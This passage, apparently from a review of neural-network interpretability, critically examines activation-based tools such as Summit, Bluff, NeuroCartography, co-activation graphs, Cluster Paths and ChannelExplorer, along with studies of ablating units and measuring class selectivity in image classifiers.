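Hohman and colleagues noticed on the class map that some classes, such as "horsecart", moved a long way between neighbouring layers. In the early layers, the classes closest to "horsecart" were machines such as harvesters, threshers and snowploughs. In the middle layers they were animals such as bison, wild boar and oxen, and at the end they were machines again. The horsecart graph contained people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, in later layers, horses' bodies with saddles and other gear.

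Hohman and colleagues interpreted this as a class with mixed associations, which is plausible because a horsecart is part animal and part machine. But early layers mostly detect simple patterns, so the early similarity to harvesters may come from straight edges or open fields and have little to do with machines. The two-dimensional map can also distort distances. Summit's list of similar classes would be a useful check on the map because it compares the full activation counts and so avoids this distortion.

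Hohman and colleagues compared the graphs for black bears and brown bears. The classes share many channels in layer mixed4c. In later layers, the graphs separate into channels for black or brown fur and for the bears' faces, while some shared channels seem to represent bears in general. The researchers inferred that InceptionV1 tells the two classes apart by colour, as people might, but warned that this was only one example.

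Here, too, the graphs could reflect what is in the photographs rather than what the network uses to classify them. Brown bears have brown fur, so a channel for brown fur will be active on their photographs even if the network distinguishes the bears by head shape. For channels in the last layer, mixed5b, the weights to the class scores show directly whether a channel helps separate the two classes. Suppose the brown-fur channel has an average activation of 4. If its weights are 0.5 to "brown bear" and 0.1 to "black bear", it adds 1.6 to the difference between the two scores, in favour of "brown bear". If both weights are 0.5, it adds nothing to the difference, however prominent it is in the graph. Hohman and colleagues don't report these weights. Another simple test would be to recolour the fur in a photograph and see whether the predicted class changes.

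In mixed5a, the graph for "strawberry" has a few large channels, while the graph for "drum" has many small ones. Hohman and colleagues took this to mean that the network already has specific detectors for strawberries by this layer but still has to combine several detectors to represent a drum.

But drums probably also vary more than strawberries, and Summit doesn't record which channels were active together. Suppose the drum photographs are split equally among snare drums, bongos, drum kits and kettledrums, and the network has one detector for each. The graph would then show four fairly small channels, although the network needs only one of them for any single photograph.

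### Channels that respond to every photograph

Hohman and colleagues removed five channels, including one that responds to the image frame, before regenerating their graphs. These channels show a problem with using activation to measure importance. A channel that responds equally to every photograph can't help the network tell photographs apart, however strong its response.

Hohman and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that the features are irrelevant, as they claimed, because a network may still use a channel that isn't specific to any class, such as one that detects the image frame. Many convolutional networks add a border of zeros, called padding, around each map so that filters can be applied at the edges. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, found 58 filters in a version of InceptionV1 that detect this border. Channel 67 of mixed3a may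 well be one of these filters or receive its signal from one.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested whether such filters matter in ResNet-50, which has 81 of them. For these filters only, they replaced the zeros with a mirror image of the neighbouring values, which made the border harder for them to detect. Across the validation photographs, the total probability that the network gave to "drum" fell by 9%, while that of "cheetah" rose by 10%. The same change to 81 other filters had little effect on most classes. The border filters thus influence the class probabilities, but changing them rarely altered the network's answer, which differed for only 67 of the 5,000 photographs with the largest changes in class scores.

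Language models provide a more extreme case. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the typical one and stay almost the same whatever the text. Setting four of these to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but fixing them at their average values left accuracy unchanged. The model therefore needs these values, even though they carry almost no information about the particular text.

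Removing the five channels from Summit still made sense, because readers want to know what distinguishes a class. But the network may use a channel with a high activation count for that class, for every class, or hardly at all.

### A classifier built from a few channels

Hohman and colleagues also noticed that some classes, such as "zebra" and "green mamba" (a snake), have only a few important channels in the middle layers. They suggested that these channels might already contain enough information to recognise the class. They proposed, but didn't build or test, a simple classifier trained only on the maximum activations of the channels that respond most to each class, whichever layer those channels are in.

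They also mentioned a possible reason the idea might not carry over to other networks. During training, InceptionV1 has extra classifiers attached to its middle layers, which encourage these layers to separate the classes early. Networks without such classifiers may not have single channels so closely tied to one class.

A channel can also be a poor zebra detector even though it responds to nearly every zebra. Suppose that a stripe channel is active on 95% of the 1,280 zebra photographs and on 2% of the other 1.28 million photographs in the training set. That is about 1,200 zebra photographs and 25,600 others, so only about one in 22 of the photographs that activate it shows a zebra. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* found this kind of confusion in ResNet-101, which often mixes up tigers, tiger cats and tabby cats in photographs with stripes.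 The proposed classifier might avoid some of these errors, since it would also receive the channels selected for other classes and could use them to rule out a tiger.

### What chosen examples can establish

Hohman and colleagues chose their examples from 1,000 classes, and they don't report how many graphs they looked at or how many were unremarkable. In a large set of graphs, some will suggest a neat but false explanation by chance. If only 1% of the graphs did, there would still be about ten to choose from.

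*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this kind of problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper points out that many interpretability methods also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and recommends running each method on such a network for comparison.

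Summit does not include a comparison with a random network. It would produce a graph for one too, but the pictures of that network's channels would probably look meaningless, so a reader might not be fooled. A more informative test would keep the trained network and change the photographs, for example to 1,280 photographs of people holding things other than fish. If the same hand channels appeared, their presence in the tench graph would be weak evidence of how the network recognises tench.

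*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. The tench example has this problem. Summit measures which channels respond to the photographs, but the Summit paper's opening figure describes the prediction as "dependent on" the feature for hands holding fish.

The examples are still useful as a source of hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, encourage researchers to turn their intuitions into clear hypotheses that a test could prove wrong. The tench graph was useful in this way because it led people to look at the training photographs and gave later researchers something to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers should use such a hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention, and should state in advance what would count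 as failure. For the tench, one could predict that ablating the hand channels will make the network miss more tench held by people, but not more tench in nets. If misses increased equally for both, or for neither, the hypothesis would be wrong.

It is also unclear whether other people would have found the same things. Hohman and colleagues presented Summit to researchers at companies and government laboratories and discussed plans for long-term studies, but the paper contains no user study. Labels such as "quills" and "hands holding fish" are the team's own interpretations of the pictures, and nobody else labelled the channels independently for comparison.

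## Later tools that group channels or compare sets of images

Summit draws one class at a time and gives every channel its own node, so a user has to compare many pictures by hand to find out why the network confuses two classes or which channels detect the same thing. Several later tools automate part of this comparison. Like Summit, they start from activations, so a unit can appear in their graphs without affecting the network's answer. Unlike Hohman and colleagues, some of their creators switched units on or off to see what happened.

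### Normal and attacked photographs in one graph

Das, Park and colleagues (2020) adapted Summit's method to adversarial examples in *Bluff*. In the attacks they studied, the attacker chooses a target class, then repeatedly changes the pixels to make this class more probable, while keeping the total change below a limit called the attack strength. For each pair of classes, Bluff compares normal photographs of the original class, normal photographs of the target class, and attacked photographs that InceptionV1 now assigns to the target class.

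These sets differ in size and counts would favour the largest, so Bluff uses medians. It takes a channel's maximum activation on each photograph and then the median over the set, and does the same for the influence of one channel on another. In the earlier example with five channels and three photographs, A had maxima of 8, 3 and 14, and B had 5, 9 and 3. Counting how often each channel was in a photograph's top two put B first, with 3 against 2 for A. The medians are 8 for A and 5 for B, which puts A first.

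The median also has a drawback, because it doesn't reflect anything that happens on fewer than half of the photographs. Suppose again that the drum photographs are split equally among four kinds of drum, each with its own detector. Each detector is inactive on three quarters of the photographs, so its median is zero. Summit could show the four detectors as small channels, but Bluff would show none of them.

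In each layer, Bluff keeps the ten channels with the highest medians for each set of normal photographs, and the top five for the attacked photographs at each attack strength. It sorts the channels into those important only to the original class, only to the target class, to both, or only to attacked photographs. It can also highlight the channels whose medians the attack raised or lowered most.

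In one example, the attack made the network classify giant pandas as armadillos. It activated a channel for brown birds, which Das and colleagues think also matches an armadillo's small, roundish, brown body. In later layers, it activated channels for scales, bumps and mesh patterns. AEVis had traced a similar failure on pandas to an ear channel that stopped responding. Both explanations could be right, since an attack can suppress some channels and excite others.

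In the second example, an attack that made the network misclassify images of diamondback snakes as vine snakes excited several channels for blue things, such as blue birds, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues concluded that the attack uses the blue channels to indirectly excite the channels for green leaves and green bumps, which normally respond to vine snakes.

They also compared a weak attack (strength 0.1) with a strong one (0.5) on the same snakes. The weak attack activated 28 channels that were important to neither class, including channels for spider legs and car bonnets, while the strong attack activated only nine. The same was true for ambulances misread as street signs (42 versus 16) and for the pandas (29 versus 8). They inferred that weak attacks work by activating many unrelated features.

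Other explanations are possible. Bluff shows only the highest-ranked channels, so a strong attack that brings more of the target's channels to the top pushes unrelated channels out of the graph, even if they are as active as before. The two sets of photographs may also differ, because Bluff includes only successful attacks, and a weak attack may succeed mainly on photographs that were already hard for the network to classify.

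Das and colleagues planned to let users delete a channel and see how the prediction changes, but had not yet built this feature. It would be a good way to test whether the attack works through the blue channels. If it does, deleting them should make the network classify many of the attacked photographs as diamondbacks again. If the added noise merely happens to contain some blue, the network should still classify them as vine snakes.

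### Merging channels that respond alike

InceptionV1 has several channels for dog faces, and Summit would show each separately. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) merges such channels into groups and uses the groups as nodes. It first finds channels in the same layer that respond most strongly to the same photographs, then checks whether they respond to the same parts of those photographs.

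For the first step, they take the 200 photographs that activate each channel most, out of 1.2 million. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the sets for two channels, their Jaccard similarity is the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(X_i, X_j) = \frac{|X_i \cap X_j|}{|X_i \cup X_j|}$$

If two channels had sets of only four photographs, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, they would share two of the six distinct photographs, so their similarity would be 1/3. The similarity is 0 if the sets share no photographs and 1 if they are identical.

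Calculating this similarity for every pair is slow, since mixed5b alone has over 500,000 pairs of channels, so Park and colleagues estimate it by min-hashing. This amounts to shuffling all the photographs and noting, for each channel, which of its own photographs comes first. In the small example, each of the six photographs is equally likely to come before the other five. The two channels have the same first photograph only when number 3 or 4 comes first among the six. The probability of this is 2/6, which equals the Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches over many shuffles approaches that similarity.

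Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing the channels pair by pair. It divides the shuffles into 2,000 bands of three. Within each band, channels with the same three results go into the same bucket, and two channels that share a bucket in at least one band end up in the same preliminary group. For a pair with similarity $s$, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - s^3)^{2000}$$

Two channels that share 10 of their 200 photographs have a 3% chance of being grouped, rising to 25% if they share 20 and 94% if they share 40. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of channels, not its square.

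Channels for cars and for roads may well be in the same preliminary group, because many photographs show both. The second step separates them by comparing their activation maps on up to 100 of the group's top photographs. It marks every position where a channel has a positive activation, then calculates the Jaccard similarity of the marked areas. If one channel is active at ten positions and another at eight, with six in common, the similarity is 6/12 = 0.5. This step also groups channels by hashing, this time with 20 bands of 15. On any one photograph, two channels with a similarity of 0.5 almost never match, while two with a similarity of 0.9 match 99% of the time.

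The method merges two channels if they match on a single photograph, and even a weak positive activation counts. On a close-up of a brown dog, for instance, a channel for fur and a channel for brown could cover nearly the same area and be merged. In a study, most of the groups made sense to crowd workers. But the method can't split a polysemantic channel, so it can't put each meaning of the channel for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs in a suitable group.

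For each class, NeuroCartography counts how often each channel is among the five most active in its layer. A group's importance is the average count of its members, or of its top ten if it has more than ten. Averaging can hide an important channel. If one dog-face channel is in the top five for 90% of Maltese photographs and the other nine in its group are each there for 10%, the group averages 18% and may rank below a lone channel with 20%.

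Park and colleagues also placed all channels on a map, with those that share top photographs close together. A few channels were far from all the others, and these responded to watermarks. Watermarks can appear on photographs of anything, so these channels don't regularly share top photographs with any others.

The most original part of the tool is the "concept cascade", in which the user switches on a group without giving the network an image. NeuroCartography sets every value in the group's activation maps to 1, passes them through the later layers, and shows which groups become active. Switching on a dog-face group in mixed4c activated later groups for furry dog faces. Some of the activated groups were important to the "Maltese dog" class, while others, such as one for bear faces, were less important. The dog-face group also activated channels for other breeds, such as beagles.

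The cascade is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than Summit's edges of what one group can cause in later layers, and it covers several layers at once. But no photograph shows a dog's face at every position, and a constant map removes all information about position. A filter with a weight of 3 on its left side and −3 on its right would respond to the edge of a dog's face, but its output on the constant map is 3 − 3 = 0. The cascade can therefore miss real connections. It can also exaggerate others, because some other active channel might suppress the later group on a real photograph. It doesn't show whether the later groups need the dog-face channels to recognise a Maltese in a real photograph.

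### Correlations instead of connections

Summit, Bluff and NeuroCartography use the network's weights to decide which nodes to connect. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) instead connect units whose activations rise and fall together. The nodes of their co-activation graph are units from all layers, including the output unit of each class. An edge's weight is the Spearman correlation between two units over a set of test images, which measures how similarly the units rank those images. They first average each convolutional channel's activation map into a single number.

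They kept only correlations above 0.3, a threshold they chose by trial. For MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this left 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, about 2% of all possible pairs.

Two units can be linked in this graph even if no signal passes between them. For example, a fur channel and a grass channel in the same layer will be linked if both respond to photographs of sheepdogs on lawns, although neither feeds into the other. But the graph can also link a class directly to a unit many layers earlier, which Summit can't do.

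Horta and colleagues then used the Louvain algorithm to find communities, which are groups of nodes linked more strongly to one another than to the rest of the graph. The classes are nodes too, so each class belongs to a community. Higher modularity means the communities are more clearly separated. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, Horta (2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis on an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

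| | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| First community | Deer, dog, horse | Airplane, cat, dog, ship |
| Second community | Frog, bird, cat | Automobile, bird |
| Third community | Airplane, ship, truck, automobile | Deer, frog, horse, truck |
| Modularity | 0.489 | 0.22 |

The trained network separates animals from vehicles, and a setting that produces larger communities merges the two animal groups. The untrained network mixes animals and vehicles in all three communities, so the grouping comes from training rather than from the method alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this comparison with an untrained network.

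Horta also checked whether classes that share many units in the graph are the ones the network confuses. The correlation between the overlap of two classes and the number of mistakes between them was 0.50 for handwritten digits and 0.66 for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. This is not very surprising, because if a network often gives "shirt" a high score on pictures of T-shirts, the outputs for "shirt" and "T-shirt" will correlate with many of the same units, whatever caused the high score. The overlap may therefore reflect the confusion without showing its cause.

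For the larger datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Horta built taxonomies of the classes. The method represents each node as a list of numbers that places it near its neighbours in the graph, then uses a clustering algorithm to merge nearby classes step by step into a tree. Each branch gets the label that best fits its members, such as "animal" if it contains all the animals. Horta compared the distances between classes with how often the network confuses them and how similar they are in meaning, and compared the trees with WordNet, a hierarchy of English words. The trees from ResNets designed to take account of a class hierarchy came closest to WordNet, which supports the method because these networks should organise their classes this way.

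Grouping classes by which ones a network confuses is different from grouping them by meaning. A network might confuse a coral reef with a cliff because both look like rough stone, even though they are far apart in meaning. A taxonomy that put them together might describe the network well despite matching WordNet poorly.

Horta and colleagues also removed units from the networks one by one. In all three networks, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the units with the highest PageRank scores first, and held up longer when they started with the lowest. Ranking the units by the total weight of their edges was less reliable, and for Fashion-MNIST the effect was reversed. This is odd, because the two rankings usually agree closely in an undirected graph. If the PageRank walker never jumped, the time it spent at each node would be exactly proportional to the total weight of the node's edges.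 They point out that a unit with a low total can still have a high PageRank, but this doesn't explain why the results differ so much.

Another test in Horta's thesis manually activated, for each class, the units of one hidden layer that correlated most with the class output. Seven units were enough to make the Fashion-MNIST network predict the intended class for all ten classes, and the digit network did so for 80%. Guessing would succeed for about 10%, so the correlations identify units that can push the network towards a class.

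*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends the method from image classifiers to networks that have learned by trial and error which actions to take. It uses the same graphs, with PageRank and Louvain communities.

### Following photographs through the layers

Summit's counts can't show which channels were active on the same photograph. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) avoids this problem by grouping photographs instead of channels. In each chosen layer, it divides the training photographs into a fixed number of clusters with similar activations. A new photograph gets the number of the nearest cluster in each layer, and the sequence of numbers, such as 2→5→1, is its path. If photographs of snare drums and kettledrums activate different channels, they can follow different paths even though both belong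 to the same class.

To test whether paths can expose a shortcut, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, after adding a red patch to 90% of the cats and a blue patch to 90% of the dogs. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same patches. When they chose the patch colours at random, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, because the network had learned the patches and almost nothing about the animals.

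Kroeger and Bindschaedler measured the purity of the paths, which is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path. It was 0.96 with the original patches and 0.54 with random ones. These values almost equal the network's accuracy, as expected, because the last clusters come from the output layer. Images with the same path therefore mostly get the same answer, and the purity of a path is roughly the share of correct answers on it. The drop in purity thus provides little information beyond the drop in accuracy.

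The images on each path are better evidence. One path contained 4,526 dogs and 52 cats, and all but two of these images had blue patches, so at least 50 cats with blue patches followed the same path as the dogs. Nearly all the images on another path showed cats with red patches, but 41 showed dogs, at least 36 of them with red patches. When an image's patch colour and animal indicated different classes, its path matched the colour. A user who looked at these images could discover the shortcut without knowing about it in advance.

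The next experiments used a network that sorts celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset into five hair classes (bald, black, blond, brown and grey). To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second, simpler classifier to predict the network's output from the path alone. It predicted the output correctly for 81% of the portraits with five clusters in the last layer and for about 90% with 15, after which accuracy levelled off.

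So a path retains most of the information needed to predict the answer. That is weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because it doesn't show that the network uses the features that portraits on a path share. For example, the portraits on one path for grey hair showed men in formal suits. Kroeger and Bindschaedler concluded that clothing very likely influenced the answer, but grey-haired men in CelebA may just wear suits more often. They acknowledge elsewhere that paths give statistical correlations rather than causal evidence. Changing the clothes in a portrait without changing the hair would test their conclusion.

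Path agreement is the share of layers in which a photograph stays in the same cluster after a small change. Kroeger and Bindschaedler's headline figure is 96% under random noise. In their detailed results, agreement was at least 97% for mild noise (a standard deviation of up to 0.10) and 90% at a standard deviation of 0.25. Rotating the portraits by 10 degrees, combined with small shifts and changes of size, lowered agreement to 77%, although the network apparently kept its answer for 90% of them.

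High agreement means that the explanation is stable, not necessarily correct. With one cluster per layer, agreement would always be 100%, but the paths would not distinguish between photographs. Adding clusters makes the paths more informative, but it also makes it easier for noise to move a photograph into a different cluster. The number of possible paths also grows quickly. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 in the last, which allows 800,000 paths. ImageNet photographs followed 28,712 of them, and the 1,000 most common paths covered only 47% of the photographs.

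Rare paths can help detect unfamiliar images, regardless of what causes the network's answer. If almost no training photograph followed a path, a new photograph that follows it is probably unlike the training data. A version of the method with a different kind of clustering detected such images better than three established methods on most measures. It scored a familiar image as more normal than an unfamiliar one about 97% of the time.

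### Class hierarchies and wrong labels

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) also compares photographs, but by the channels they share. Its diagram of the network has one node per layer, which users can open to see how well that layer separates the classes. For each photograph, the tool selects a chosen fraction of the layer's channels, taking those that respond most strongly. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity between the selections for two photographs. If each photograph has 100 selected channels and they share 60, the similarity is 60/140 = 0.43. By default, the tool measures channels before ReLU and ignores the sign, so large negative responses also count as strong.

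The tool averages these similarities over pairs of photographs to get the similarity between two classes, then uses the class similarities to build a hierarchy. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues applied it to 50 ImageNet classes in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1. The tool sorted the classes into groups such as fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects, without using the meanings of the labels. Bison and ox were especially similar, as were ibex and bighorn sheep.

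Some classes split into smaller ones. Photographs of oxen formed two clusters, one mostly of musk oxen and the other of bulls, and bison in cold places clustered separately from bison in warm ones. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues retrained the last layer to distinguish these four groups, which increased the number of classes from 1,000 to 1,002, and report that accuracy stayed the same. The network must therefore already have had the information to tell the groups apart. For the bison, though, that information could be about snow rather than the animal.

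The tool also revealed wrong labels. Among 50 photographs labelled "tiger cat", a kind of striped domestic cat, a small cluster in the later layers showed tigers. Such labels may cause some of the confusion between tigers and tiger cats in other ImageNet classifiers. This use, too, doesn't depend on whether the channels affect the network's answer, because the cluster only has to draw attention to photographs that a person can then check.

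In the most direct test, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed 74% of the channels in one late layer, choosing those that barely distinguished the selected classes. Some of these channels responded to the border or a corner of every image, much like the channels that Hohman and colleagues removed from Summit. The network's mean average precision over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images hardly changed, from 0.500 to 0.498, so most of the layer was unnecessary for average performance. However, an average can hide losses in a few classes, and Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues warn that a channel with little value for the selected classes may be useful for others. Removing the same number of channels at random would show how much of the result is due to how the channels were ranked.

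ChannelExplorer covers more types of model than Summit. It works with most networks whose layers produce image-like maps, including ResNets, GANs, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In a GAN for sharpening images, the second network responded similarly to coral reefs and cliffs, and to orangutans and Persian cats, probably because of their textures. The tool is much less suited to transformers, whose attention layers don't produce such maps. Stable Diffusion builds an image in many steps, and the tool can display only one at a time.

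### Which tools test the association

All five designs find associations between classes or photographs and the units that respond to them. They differ in what their creators changed to test these associations and what they measured afterwards.

| Tool | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Pixels, through an attack | Activations of channels |
| NeuroCartography | Switched on a group of channels, without an image | Activations in later layers |
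| Co-activation graphs | Removed units, or switched on those most correlated with a class | Overall accuracy, or the predicted class |
| Cluster Paths | Patch colours, noise, rotation, position and size | Paths and accuracy |
| ChannelExplorer | Removed channels from one layer | Overall precision |

The pixel changes used with Bluff and Cluster Paths affect many units at once, as does the baseball pasted onto the photograph of a whale. The removals in co-activation graphs and ChannelExplorer act on chosen units, but overall accuracy doesn't show which classes depend on them. Only Horta's test with the most correlated units linked particular units to a particular class by changing the units themselves. It showed that switching them on can be enough to produce the class. To find out whether the network can still recognise the class without them, researchers have to switch them off and measure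 the accuracy for that class separately.

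## Whether a class depends on the units it activates most

Several teams have run this kind of test on image classifiers, switching off one unit and measuring how much worse the network does on the test photographs. In 2018, one team averaged the effect over all classes and found that units devoted to a single class mattered no more than other units. Another team measured each class separately that year and found a unit whose removal lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. The results are compatible, though they seemed to contradict each other, because only the second team measured the effect on individual classes.

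### How selective a unit is

Summit's counts record how often a channel is among the more active ones on photographs of a class. Most of the ablation studies start from class selectivity instead, which compares a unit's response to its favourite class with its response to all the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

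$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation across all other classes. A channel's activation on each input is the average of its activation map. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Suppose a channel has a mean activation of 6 on sheepdogs, 2 on huskies, 1 on tench and 0 on drums. The other three classes average 1, so the channel's selectivity for sheepdogs is (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 0.71. A second channel has a mean of 60 on sheepdogs and 58 on each of the others, so its selectivity is 2/118, or about 0.02. The second channel would rank far higher in Summit's graph for "sheepdog", although its activation barely distinguishes sheepdogs from the other classes.

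The index can also overstate selectivity when there are many classes. If a channel has a mean activation of 6 on each of 100 dog breeds and 0 on 900 other classes, its selectivity is 0.82, even though it doesn't distinguish between the breeds. Morcos and colleagues mention the opposite problem, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

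### Replacing a unit with zero or its average

Researchers usually replace an ablated unit's activation with zero or with its average over many photographs, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a channel's activation is always between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero changes the next layer's input by about 10 on every photograph, which can do a lot of damage even if the channel carries little information. Setting it to its average of about 10 removes only the small variation. The huge activations in LLaMA2-7B are an extreme case of this.

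Setting a usually inactive channel to zero disturbs the network less than fixing it at its average. Suppose a channel's activation is 10 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. Setting it to zero changes its activation only on the photographs where it was active, while fixing it at 1 changes its activation on all of them. If the channel detects beds, the next layer then receives a weak bed signal even for photographs of beaches.

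This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In this comparison they ablated increasing numbers of channels together, so the false signals could add up. They used zero for their other experiments. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) also reports more stable results with zero when ablating neurons in models that score language models' answers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a unit to zero and fixing it at its average as different doses of the same intervention.

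### The effect on all classes together

Morcos and colleagues asked whether selective units matter more to a network than unselective ones. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the test loss rose. This loss is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

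For the digits, selectivity and the damage from ablation were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

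Morcos and colleagues concluded that it may be misleading to study a network through its most selective units or through images synthesised to activate single units, which would include the pictures in Summit. But they acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels, which most of Summit's labels describe.

Averaging over classes also makes specialised units look unimportant. Removing a unit that affects only one of 365 equally common classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, even if the network then never recognises that class. If removing another unit lowers accuracy by 2 points on each of 100 classes, overall accuracy falls by 0.55 points, so that unit appears twice as important.

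This can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because with only ten classes, losing one completely would lower overall accuracy by 10 points. Redundancy is a plausible explanation. Each of the network's last three layers has 512 channels for ten classes, so many channels may have similar functions.

### The effect on each class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured the accuracy of every class. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset with 365 classes of scenes and 200 test photographs per class.

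In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, unit 115 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". The unit whose removal lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points was in the same network, and removing it also lowered accuracy for "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

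The worst result among 365 classes will look bad even if the changes are random. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the answer is correct on 4% of photographs, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 photographs per class, a typical class would gain or lose about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the worst class would lose about 4. Drops of more than 10 points on Places are therefore hard to explain by chance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test photographs per class, the worst class would lose about 9 points, so a 10-point drop would be much weaker evidence of a real effect.

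Zhou and colleagues also ran a better control than this calculation, in which they removed random directions (weighted mixtures of many units). This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing actual units. The damage therefore depends on how the network divides its work among units, and isn't just the effect of removing any one direction from a layer.

They confirmed that removing a more selective unit damaged overall accuracy less, but found that it hurt the worst-hit class more. This resolves most of the apparent contradiction with Morcos and colleagues.

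### Redundancy can hide a unit's role

Even for a single class, removing one unit may not change the prediction because other units have the same effect. Suppose that "sheepdog" leads the second-highest class score by 5, and that two fur channels each contribute 4 to this lead. Removing either channel leaves a lead of 1, so the network still predicts "sheepdog", but removing both puts the class 3 behind. In an experiment that removes one channel at a time, neither would seem to matter, although the prediction depends on having at least one of them.

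Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed several units together. For each class, they started with the unit whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most, then added the unit with the next largest effect, and so on. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. The measured drops may be a little too large if they used the same photographs to choose the units and to measure accuracy.

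How a network was trained affects how much it relies on single units. Dropout switches off random channels during training so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one of these channels afterwards did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The network's accuracy was only 2% lower. However, removing units from the layer before did more damage than it had without dropout, so the specialised units had partly shifted to that layer.

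Redundancy may also differ between classes. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained three copies of a small network on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothes. Small ablations changed accuracy only slightly, so they removed a random half of a layer's units and averaged the results over 100 such selections.

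In the digit network, performance fell most on "7" and least on "3", although the two digits seemed equally easy to separate in the original images. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network may use more of its units for "7" or may store "3" more redundantly. Random removal can't distinguish between these explanations. In the network for Japanese characters, removing half of the first layer lowered performance by 30.9 points on one character and by only 0.4 on another.

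### Training a network to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also considered redundancy a serious problem for single-unit ablation. They cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who found a benefit from selectivity when they removed many units but not when they removed units one at a time. Ablation also removes a unit after the network has learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network could have learned the task without such units.

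Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. A network normally learns by reducing a loss that measures its classification errors. They added a term for the average selectivity of its units, $\mu_{SI}$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

In an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as at 0.35, and further reductions lowered it. A 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, even at the weakest setting tested.

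The network might have avoided the penalty by storing the same information in combinations of units. For example, two channels could each respond to many classes while the difference between them responded only to sheepdogs. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. A graph with one node per channel could therefore still miss class-selective combinations near the output.

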